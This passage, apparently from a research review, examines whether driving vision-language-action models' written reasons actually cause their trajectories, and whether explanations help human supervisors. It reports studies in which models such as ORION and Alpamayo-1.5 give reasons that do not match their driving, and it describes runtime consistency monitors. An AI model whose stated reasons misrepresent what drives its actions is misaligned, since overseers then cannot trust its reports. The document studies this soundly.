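Tao and colleagues went further and tried to prevent particular crashes. They collected 16 cases in which one of two world models planned a trajectory that led to an at-fault collision in simulation. For each case, they searched for a change to one or two blocks that would avoid the collision. In the run they used to choose the changes, the collision was avoided in 15 of the 16 cases. They then repeated each test twice with different random noise. The change avoided the collision in all three runs in 11 cases, and in six of those the vehicle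 also passed every other check each time, such as staying on the road and driving comfortably.

In one case, the car was about to hit a box truck. When the researchers changed block 460, which responds to the rear ends of cars, the car approached more slowly and did not hit the truck. When they restored the original activations, the car hit it again. The car also crashed when they changed the block in each of three random directions, so avoiding the collision depended on the direction of the change.

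It is harder to say that the car avoided the truck because it had become more aware of a vehicle ahead. Tao and colleagues had calculated the successful direction on another scene to make the car slow down, while requiring that it not weaken the block's response to cars. The random directions were not chosen to slow the car, so their failure is not very surprising. The change was also about ten times as large as the layer's original activations, which puts the network far outside its normal range. It worked even when the researchers applied it only to parts of the image away from the truck.

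A second case involved block 952, which responds to roads and is more active when the lane ahead is clear. Removing it made the car pass a parcel truck more slowly and on a different line, avoiding a collision. In this case, one of three random changes also avoided the collision. The car still collided when the block was removed only around the truck or only everywhere else.

Tao and colleagues present these as demonstrations on selected scenes. In each, the model made a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting. A stronger test of the name "car ahead" would use the same change, at a realistic size, on scenes not used in the search. The name would be useful for predicting the model's behavior if the change slowed the car behind trucks but had no effect on an empty road, while "brake" would be a better name if the change slowed the car everywhere.

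## Driving models that state their reasons in words

In the previous section's studies, researchers had to name a planner's features themselves. A vision-language-action model generates its own explanation, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but that explanation may be unrelated to how the model produced the trajectory.

### From camera images to a sentence and a trajectory

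NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a typical design. Software converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model then writes its reason one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those from the images. Finally, a trajectory decoder refines random numbers in several steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. These determine the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. In road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

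Driving models link the text and the trajectory in three ways:

- AutoVLA decodes the trajectory from the text. It writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for short movements of the car.
- Alpamayo and ORION use shared internal states. Alpamayo's decoder reads the activations that the language model computed for both the images and the text. ORION's language model answers three rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the result into a list of numbers, from which a separate planner generates the trajectory.
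- OmniDrive produces the two in parallel. Its planning stage does not receive the reasoning text, so the text cannot influence the trajectory.

A link from the text to the trajectory allows the text to influence driving but does not guarantee that it will, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo can also use the images directly when they produce the trajectory. For example, one planner might brake with strength 0.9i + 0.1t and another with strength 0.1i + 0.9t, where i is 1 if the images show a cyclist, t is 1 if the text mentions one, and each is otherwise 0. As long as the text matches the images, both planners brake fully when there is a cyclist and not at all when there is none, so ordinary driving cannot distinguish them. Removing the cyclist from the text but not from the images reveals the difference, because braking strength drops to 0.9 in the first planner and 0.1 in the second.

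### NVIDIA's case for written reasons

The NVIDIA researchers expect three benefits from written reasons. The first is safety, since the model works through alternatives in words before acting and other software can cross-check the text while the car is driving. The second is that people can read the text. The third is that developers can grade it, which gives them an additional training signal for rare situations.

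Alpamayo-R1 reports that earlier training data contained vague advice to be cautious, superficial causes such as sunny weather, and explanations based on events later in the video, which the driver could not have known about. Its own training texts, called Chain of Causation, link a specific driving decision to causes visible at the time. This reasoning is meant to control the trajectory, not just accompany it.

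Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a comparable model that outputs only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching its stated reasons to its trajectory raised the consistency between them by 37%.

Training a model on written explanations can improve its driving without making those explanations true accounts of its decisions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the texts that Alpamayo models produced before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectory often improved even where the text had stayed the same or become worse.

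Reasoning about alternatives may also fail to make a model understand causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small vision-language models on videos of accidents. One version of each model had to write what would have prevented the accident before it chose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. This made one of the models more cautious overall. Its share of correct decisions rose from 21.7% to 45.7% where stopping was right, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% where keeping the speed was right. When Oh and Lee masked objects in the videos, the models changed their decisions about equally often whether or not the masked object had caused the accident, whereas people changed theirs only when it had.

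Developers have sometimes treated agreement between the text and the trajectory as sufficient evidence that the text explains the trajectory. *ORION* (2025) illustrates the "surprising interpretability" of its method with simulated scenes in which the trajectory follows the written decision. In a later survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues are more careful, warning that a text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

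### "It states its reason, so we know its reason"

The informal argument for trusting these texts has three premises:

1. The text describes the scene correctly.
2. The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre named in the text.
3. The reason given in the text is what produced the trajectory.

Only the third makes the explanation faithful, and it can be true in two ways. The text may affect the trajectory, or both may result from the same thing, such as a cyclist ahead. In the second case the text is a correct report even though deleting it would not change the trajectory, so a thorough test has to change the scene as well as the text.

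The first premise often fails. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of texts and trajectories that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in simulations reconstructed from real drives. They considered a text reliable if the images supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning was coherent. One third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something the images did not support. For example, one text gave a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" as the reason for keeping a distance, but the vehicle was in the next lane. Texts about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, and texts about changing lanes in only 16 of 42. (Yu and colleagues selected the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving may produce fewer errors.)

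Other models do worse. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. In scenes with a pedestrian, 60% to 72% of ORION's texts mentioned objects that were not there, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models, although only ORION had been trained on CARLA. About one in seven of the ORION texts that the researchers inspected by hand also contradicted itself.

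As for the second premise, Yu and colleagues found that the trajectory matched the text in 74 of the 100 pairs with a reliable text. A study from KAIST, a South Korean university, published in October 2026, arrived at a much lower figure for sideways movements. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compared the side named in the text with the side on which the trajectory ended:

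| Model and data | Ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 scored 46%, no better than a coin toss, but the measure probably underrates it on curved roads. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the lane moves it sideways by 64² / (2 × 500), or about 4 metres, while a nudge around an obstacle may be only a metre or two. In Yu and colleagues' trash bin example, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but the lane also curved to the right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right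 to 0.54 metres left, as the text had announced.

AutoVLA's endpoints are very far apart, so its texts probably refer mostly to turns, which this measure captures well. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the trajectory. The figure of 71 of 155 is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts its own text. Measuring the endpoints from the centre of the lane would give a better figure.

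### Editing the reasons

To test the third premise, the KAIST researchers edited each model's own text and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated nuScenes drives, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV data. They made five kinds of edit:

- "delete" removes the text;
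- "filler" replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens;
- "swap" inserts a decision from another scene;
- "mistake" has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from a nudge to the left to a nudge to the right;
- "negate" uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to proceeding on a clear road.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

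effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

If a rewritten decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. As a yardstick, they blanked the camera images and measured how far that moved the trajectory. The results are average displacements in metres:

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
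|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text where their stated reasons normally appear, but its meaning has little effect. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had on average 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed its meaning had 3.26%. For ORION, rewriting the decision in the text had no more effect than a paraphrase.

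Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes to the text's meaning had a clear effect, up to 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Without the text, the model apparently still plans much the same trajectory in most cases from the images and the car's motion, though a contradictory text can shift it.

The 19.46% figure does not measure how much of the decision is due to the text, because a model with blank cameras is in a situation it was never meant to handle. The displacement measures distance but not direction, so a trajectory that moved 0.64 metres may not have moved the way the new text prescribed. Every false text also conflicts with the images, and a car that drove on past a visible pedestrian because of a false sentence would be dangerous. Weak influence can therefore be safer, even though it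 makes the text a poorer explanation.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the text unchanged and erased the object it named from the images, using software that also removes shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. When the models then wrote new texts, none mentioned the missing object. This supports the first premise, because it shows that the original mentions depended on the images.

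The new trajectories did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. Without the truck, the new text gave another vehicle as the reason to nudge left, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. The published examples do not show how often this happens.

### CausalDriveBench and Alpamayo-1.5

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about the same model. It mainly tests whether models can tell which objects in a scene matter. The researchers sorted the objects in nuScenes scenes into those that affect the car now (active), those that could soon affect it (dormant), and distractors. A green light might be active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb dormant, and a parked car a distractor. They derived 7,285 questions from these labels.

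Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model used for comparison, scored 70.6%. Formatting may explain part of the gap, because the scoring software marked as wrong any answer it could not read as a yes, a no or a letter. Across 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy (−0.1), but this comparison between models does not show whether the text influences the trajectory within any one of them.

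Chembu and colleagues tested that influence separately, in a single scene where the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's text with five others, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. With Alpamayo-1.5, all five produced practically the same trajectory, even when the researchers hid the images, the ego status or both. They conclude that its trajectory decoder never reads the text. The text also had no effect on OpenREAD, another driving model, while it had the images, but it did have an effect once they were hidden.

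### Why the studies disagree

The Uber study provides a third measurement of Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues inserted texts while the simulated car drove along an empty road. A text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, a text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and a text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The trajectory therefore moved in the direction the text prescribed, which the KAIST displacements could not show. The effects accumulated when the inserted text stayed in place. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, the simulated car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

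| | CausalDriveBench | KAIST | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One, at a green light | 349 real driving events | Many moments on two empty simulated roads |
| Measure | Visual comparison of plotted trajectories | Displacement, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Change in planned distance |
| Effect of the text on Alpamayo-1.5 | None visible | 0.48–0.64 m for changes of meaning | 0.33–0.39 m less for braking texts |

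Much of the disagreement could come from these differences. A shift of half a metre is hard to see on a plot of a trajectory dozens of metres long, especially if only the car's speed changes along the same straight line. The scene matters too. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text has less influence when the images give a strong signal of their own, as a green light over an open junction may. Their figures probably exaggerate the text's influence, because CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5, which may therefore rely less on them.

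One result remains unexplained. The text had no effect even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the ego status. It should have had its greatest effect then, because it was the only description of the scene left. Perhaps the replacement text never reached the trajectory decoder in their set-up. Repeating the test with a scene and a text that had produced a large effect in the KAIST study would show whether it did.

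The KAIST and Uber results deserve more weight because they cover many scenes and measure the effect in metres. Nguyen and colleagues also checked their method by removing each model's own text and putting it back, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. The text probably influences Alpamayo-1.5 to a limited extent, and in some scenes not at all.

The two studies also agree about ORION. One of its texts made it plan to drive more slowly, and Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of that text into nonsense. The original shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average, and the shuffled version by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's text therefore influences the trajectory, but not through its meaning.

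### Rewarding faithfulness during training

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues proposed a way to train models towards more faithful texts. Their model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision such as "yield", and finally produces a trajectory. A second network, which they call Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent:

- the images and the description;
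- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the trajectory;
- the justification and the trajectory.

The reward combines the accuracy of the trajectory with the sum of the logarithms of these five probabilities. If all five are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so a single broken link is expensive. (The model also earns a reward for keeping to the required format.)

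They tested the method on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| Training | Average trajectory error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward with Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Consistency was 18 percentage points higher than with training for accuracy alone, but trajectory error was also about 4% higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and judged its final texts, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce texts that Gemini rates well. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, which limits this concern but does not remove it.

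The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

These results don't show whether the text gained any influence on the trajectory, because nobody edited the new model's text. Results from the two Alpamayo models hint that such training can increase that influence. In the KAIST study, negating the decision had an effect of 0.10 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 metres in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in the older model. The KAIST researchers describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two versions they tested, but Nguyen and colleagues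 report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause is uncertain.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewards for consistency are why Alpamayo-1.5 did so badly on their questions, since a model that must match its text to typical driving may lose the ability to reason about unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers regardless of its trajectory, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general-purpose model it was built on. But this comparison covers very few models, which differ in many other ways, and nobody has retrained one of them with the other's reward.

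### Checking the text while the car drives

Engineers can compare each text with its trajectory and raise an alarm if they differ, instead of retraining the model. Yu and colleagues built such a monitor for Alpamayo-1.5, in which another AI model scores the consistency between the text and the planned positions from 1 to 5. Their best version also gives the scoring model each position's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map, so that following a bend no longer looks like a turn.

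The monitor was tested on the 100 pairs of text and trajectory with reliable texts, 26 of which people had labelled inconsistent. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it found 21 of the 26 and raised 4 false alarms. Without the lane information, it found 18 and raised 15 false alarms. A simpler monitor, which translates text and trajectory into a fixed list of manoeuvres and compares them, found only 9. It reconstructs the check that NVIDIA used to reward consistency in Alpamayo-R1. If the original check is similarly crude, the 37% gain that NVIDIA reported may be weak evidence of agreement as a person would judge it.

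Inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Of the 26 inconsistent trajectories, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. The best version of the monitor flagged 7 of these 9 unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and only one judge was fast enough to keep up. It took 0.10 seconds per check and raised 22 false alarms, while one large judge took 3.75 seconds. For another judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistencies it found from 88% to 60%. The monitor also depends on reliable texts, which people had selected by hand. On the road, other software would first have to recognise the third of texts that are unreliable.

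### Agreement without influence

A mismatch between text and trajectory shows that the model did not carry out its written decision, as when it writes that it will turn left but plans to go straight on. A match reveals much less about what caused the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their strict definition of faithfulness, a faithful model's texts must always be consistent. They point out that the reverse does not hold, because a model can write perfectly consistent texts and still compute its trajectory without using them.

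Ranking the tested models by how consistently their driving matches their text would put the least faithful text near the top. In the Uber study, ORION's speed matched its text more consistently than either Alpamayo model's did as the car approached most obstacles, yet shuffling the words made no difference to its driving. AutoVLA went to its stated side in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, but changing the meaning of its text never had more than about 10% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Alpamayo-1.5 had the lowest agreement between text and driving in the KAIST comparison, but the meaning of its text had the most influence on its driving.

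A consistency check also does not reveal which object a model responded to. In the earlier example of a cyclist passing a parked van, if the text were "slow down for the cyclist", any trajectory that slows down would pass the check, even if the planner was braking for the van.

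## Do explanations make human supervision safer?

A faithful explanation can still fail the person who is watching the vehicle, for example by arriving too late or drawing their eyes away from the road. The case for giving explanations to supervisors therefore needs evidence about people as well as networks. Advocates usually argue from safety, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing will miss some of a controller's failures.
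2. A supervisor can catch those failures only by anticipating what the controller will do.
3. Explanations improve that anticipation without costing too much time or causing misplaced trust.
4. Manufacturers should therefore not deploy opaque controllers without explanations.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that explanations are valuable for safety, but acknowledge that researchers had not yet studied this rigorously.

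### Failures that survive testing

Suppose a planner has 50 faults, each of which causes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 100 million kilometres on average. In a test of 10 million kilometres, each fault has a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of never appearing, so the test would expose about five. If engineers fixed those five and released the planner to the public, the other 45 would together cause a dangerous manoeuvre about once every 2.2 million kilometres.

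Simulators add test distance cheaply, but only in situations their builders can reproduce, and formal proofs cover only inputs that someone can define mathematically. Eriksson analysed the European Union's approval rules for automated driving and concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties. Regulators and manufacturers instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on the market.

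The premise about testing therefore holds, but it does not establish how dangerous the remaining failures are or whether a supervisor is the best protection against them.

### What a supervisor has to anticipate

Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness. It has three levels, which *The Impact of Various Cockpit Display Interfaces on Novice Pilots’ Mental Workload* lists as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor needs all three for the traffic and again for the controller:

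| Level | The traffic | The controller |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is a cyclist behind a parked van | The car is holding its speed |
| Comprehension | The cyclist will have to move out | The planner is not responding to the cyclist |
| Projection | The cyclist will soon be in the car's path | The car will not slow down in time |

An experienced driver can fill in the middle column by looking through the windscreen. The right column is harder to fill in, and explanations are meant to help with it.

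Zhang and colleagues describe two roles for people who supervise ships from the shore. Some follow the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the ship's software alerts them that help is needed. Operators' unsafe actions occur mostly during handovers and emergencies, when someone who was standing by has to build up all three levels at once.

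A supervisor can catch failures by reacting to what a vehicle is already doing, as well as by anticipating them. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and a working planner would start to brake gently at a distance of 150 metres. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in 56 metres, and the car travels another 45 metres if the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react. That leaves 49 metres, or 1.6 seconds, in which to notice that the car isn't braking. A supervisor who suspected that the planner would ignore the lorry would already have a foot over the brake pedal.

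At sea, a supervisor can often react to a controller's mistake in time to prevent an accident. Two ships 11 kilometres apart, each heading straight for the other at 10 metres per second, will meet in about nine minutes. An officer who sees the ship fail to turn can still take over, although a large vessel may need several of those minutes to respond.

### Ship navigators and Army pilots

The most relevant experiment on ships comes from Koen van de Merwe's doctoral research in Norway. According to the thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding collisions, then designed displays with help from five.

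In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an automated system that avoids collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

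The navigators had better situation awareness with the more transparent displays, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic generally made everything harder, but transparency cancelled its effect on comprehension. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution about using such displays where time is short.

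The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment is good evidence about how well people understand it but weaker evidence about how well they intervene. Some of the improvement may also have come from reading answers off the display, since navigators who were shown the system's reasoning could do this for any question about it.

US Army researchers obtained nearly the opposite result. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 Army aviators a computer test with four simultaneous subtasks. Software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over part of the work. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and the reasons for it, or opaque. The handover was either voluntary or forced, and every pilot completed a session with each of the four combinations of display and handover.

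The transparent display raised the pilots' workload and made them worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. With the opaque display, they were better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. Transparency had no significant effect on their trust, which depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary. The type of handover also had a larger effect on situation awareness (effect size η² = 0.58) than the display did (η² = 0.29). Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on request or in selected phases of a flight.

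The two experiments may be compatible. The navigators' job was to interpret the display, whereas the pilots had to read theirs while doing four other tasks. The explanations probably also differed in usefulness, because a reason for taking work off an overloaded pilot helps less in predicting the next few minutes than a reason for turning a ship to starboard. Repeating the navigators' experiment with a second task, such as answering radio calls, would show whether the explanations still help.

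Earlier studies also report conflicting results on workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 articles in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In one experiment, people looked at the display for longer as it became more transparent. In another, the added text raised participants' workload, and they reported the extra reading as physical effort. In other experiments, workload stayed the same or fell.

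### Explaining the system in advance

Supervisors can also learn how a system works before they start, which takes no time during the manoeuvre. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship to avoid other ships. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, a decision aid recommended a turn to the left or right, and the student had 8 seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The aid gave each turn a penalty of 0 to 1 for passing too close, for straying from the course and for breaking the collision rules, and recommended the turn with the lower total. The students knew the three criteria in advance. They also knew the aid could be wrong, but not that it would be wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

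They followed the aid more often than students in an earlier experiment, who followed it 71% of the time, and they performed better. However, the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions. The earlier version did not take into account the collision rules, which the students had learned, so the new version's advice was more likely to match what they would have done anyway. This could explain some of the improvement.

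In a second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence next to each recommendation, but this had no benefit. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Transparency therefore seems to help on average, though a particular display may not.

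Supervisors should follow good advice, but they are there to catch the aid's errors. A student who obeyed the aid in all 32 encounters would have been right in 28 (87.5%) and would have missed all four of its errors. An explanation that raises compliance in every encounter could therefore improve the average result while causing students to miss more of the aid's errors.

Online participants predicted a car's behaviour better with CW-Net's explanations, but they did not have to intervene. The trial with four ship's officers had no comparison group without explanations.

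### Two seconds at motorway speed

In the example with the stationary lorry, the car travels 60 metres while its supervisor spends two seconds reading an explanation, but it had only 49 metres to spare. The brakes come on 45 metres before the lorry, and the car hits it at about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h. A ship at 10 metres per second travels only 20 metres in the same time. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, a takeover in a car, including the driver's manoeuvre, usually lasts a few seconds. Reading an explanation that arrives with the takeover request uses up much of that time.

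Drivers may not be good judges of whether explanations make them safer. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 people in a driving simulator. They preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. Asking drivers which display they like could therefore lead a manufacturer to choose the more dangerous one.

An obvious remedy is to explain less often. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites earlier findings that continuous explanations can overload drivers and that drivers prefer to hear the reason just before the car acts.

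Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested the content and timing of explanations using mixed-reality displays in real vehicles on the road. The displays showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing the car's perception improved participants' situation awareness, trust and sense of safety without adding to their mental burden, even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did. In the terms used earlier, participants benefited from transparency without explainability. Kim and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to display an explanation, which is particularly useful for people who feel overwhelmed with information.

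The participants were passengers, who were not responsible for catching the car's mistakes. A clear picture of the road can be enough for a passenger, but a safety driver also needs to know whether the planner will act on what the car detects. It may not, as with the robotaxi that detected a cyclist but would have driven on.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose that explanations take account of what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may distract if the driver is already watching the pedestrian, but it is critical to safety if the driver hasn't noticed them. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could distinguish the two cases. This is a sensible way to save attention, but so far it is an untested design proposal.

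With both methods, the software can explain a hazard only after recognising it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the estimated risk stays low, the software has no pedestrian to compare with the driver's gaze, and the display stays blank. A supervisor who has learned that a blank display means an uneventful road will then be less prepared than one who never had a display. Such timing rules work best for hazards that the car has recognised, which are often the ones it can handle.

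### Trust in wrong explanations

People can trust an explanation even when it is nonsense. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular explanation tools to examine a machine-learning model trained on US census data. The tools sometimes helped them spot missing data, but the participants also misread the charts, trusted them too much, and became more eager to deploy the model even when something seemed wrong to them. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar misplaced confidence.

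The model did not drive a vehicle, and only 11 people took part. But they were professionals with time to think, and a safety driver has far less chance to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

Many vehicle studies nevertheless count higher trust as a success. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers assess a car's behaviour in unexpected situations and so increased their trust and acceptance. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite a result that explanations at the comprehension level produce the most trust but also raise workload. More trust is an improvement only if the controller is trustworthy. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, warn that strong trust may make drivers pay less attention and so handle takeovers badly. But they also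 report that drivers quickly adjust their trust once a car clearly demonstrates its limitations.

Questionnaires about trust are also a poor guide to behaviour. A driver may say they trust a car completely and still keep a foot over the brake. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between how much the students said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when explanations would do more harm than good. Suppose a supervisor without explanations catches 60 of every 100 dangerous failures. With explanations, the supervisor catches 90% of the failures that the explanation reveals, but only 20% of those for which it gives a false and reassuring reason:

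| Failures revealed by the explanation | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| 57 of 100 | 51 + 9 = 60 |
| 40 of 100 | 36 + 12 = 48 |

Below 57, the supervisor would do better without explanations. The relevant figure is how often the explanations are right when the controller is about to fail, and an average over ordinary driving includes almost no such moments. There is reason to worry about the explanations at those moments. The first decision tree for the docking ship differed most from the network in runs where the network crashed, and a third of the Alpamayo-1.5 texts that researchers examined were unreliable.

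To test directly whether explanations make supervision safer, researchers could plant faults in a controller and give explanations, some of them false, to half of the supervisors. They would then count the faults each group caught and the times it took over needlessly. Needless takeovers matter because a supervisor who brakes at every doubtful explanation would catch nearly every fault but might cause rear-end collisions.

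### Engineers and investigators have more time

The time limit largely disappears once the drive is over. An investigator with several weeks can use a method that needs several minutes of simulation to find the causes of a crash, though it would be too slow to help a safety driver. Investigators can also test an explanation before they believe it, for example by switching off the emergency brake in a replay, whereas a safety driver has only the display.

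A supervisor who catches a failure prevents one crash, but an engineer who finds its cause can remove the fault from every vehicle that runs the same software, including those without a supervisor. Engineers still have to check explanations by experiment because, as the Microsoft study shows, having time to study them does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

Investigators also need a record of the network's inputs. If the log holds only the vehicle's speed and pedal positions, they cannot reconstruct what the network received, so they cannot apply an explanation method to it. Detailed logs can therefore be more useful to an investigator than any explanation the vehicle displayed at the time.

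Ship's officers fall between the two groups. With nine minutes until a possible collision, an officer could compare two routes or run a few simulations, but could not investigate the network.

### The case against requiring explanations

An opponent can accept everything so far and still reject the conclusion, because a cyclist's safety depends on whether the car hits them, and manufacturers can reduce the risk of a collision without anyone understanding the network.

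Engineers can restrict where and when the vehicle operates. A shuttle that runs only in daylight, below 30 km/h and on ten mapped streets will meet far fewer kinds of situation than a car that goes everywhere, so tests can cover a much larger share of them. Engineers can then put the complete vehicle through thousands of scenarios and measure what it does. Driving examiners also assess candidates by watching them drive, without asking for an account of what happened in their brains.

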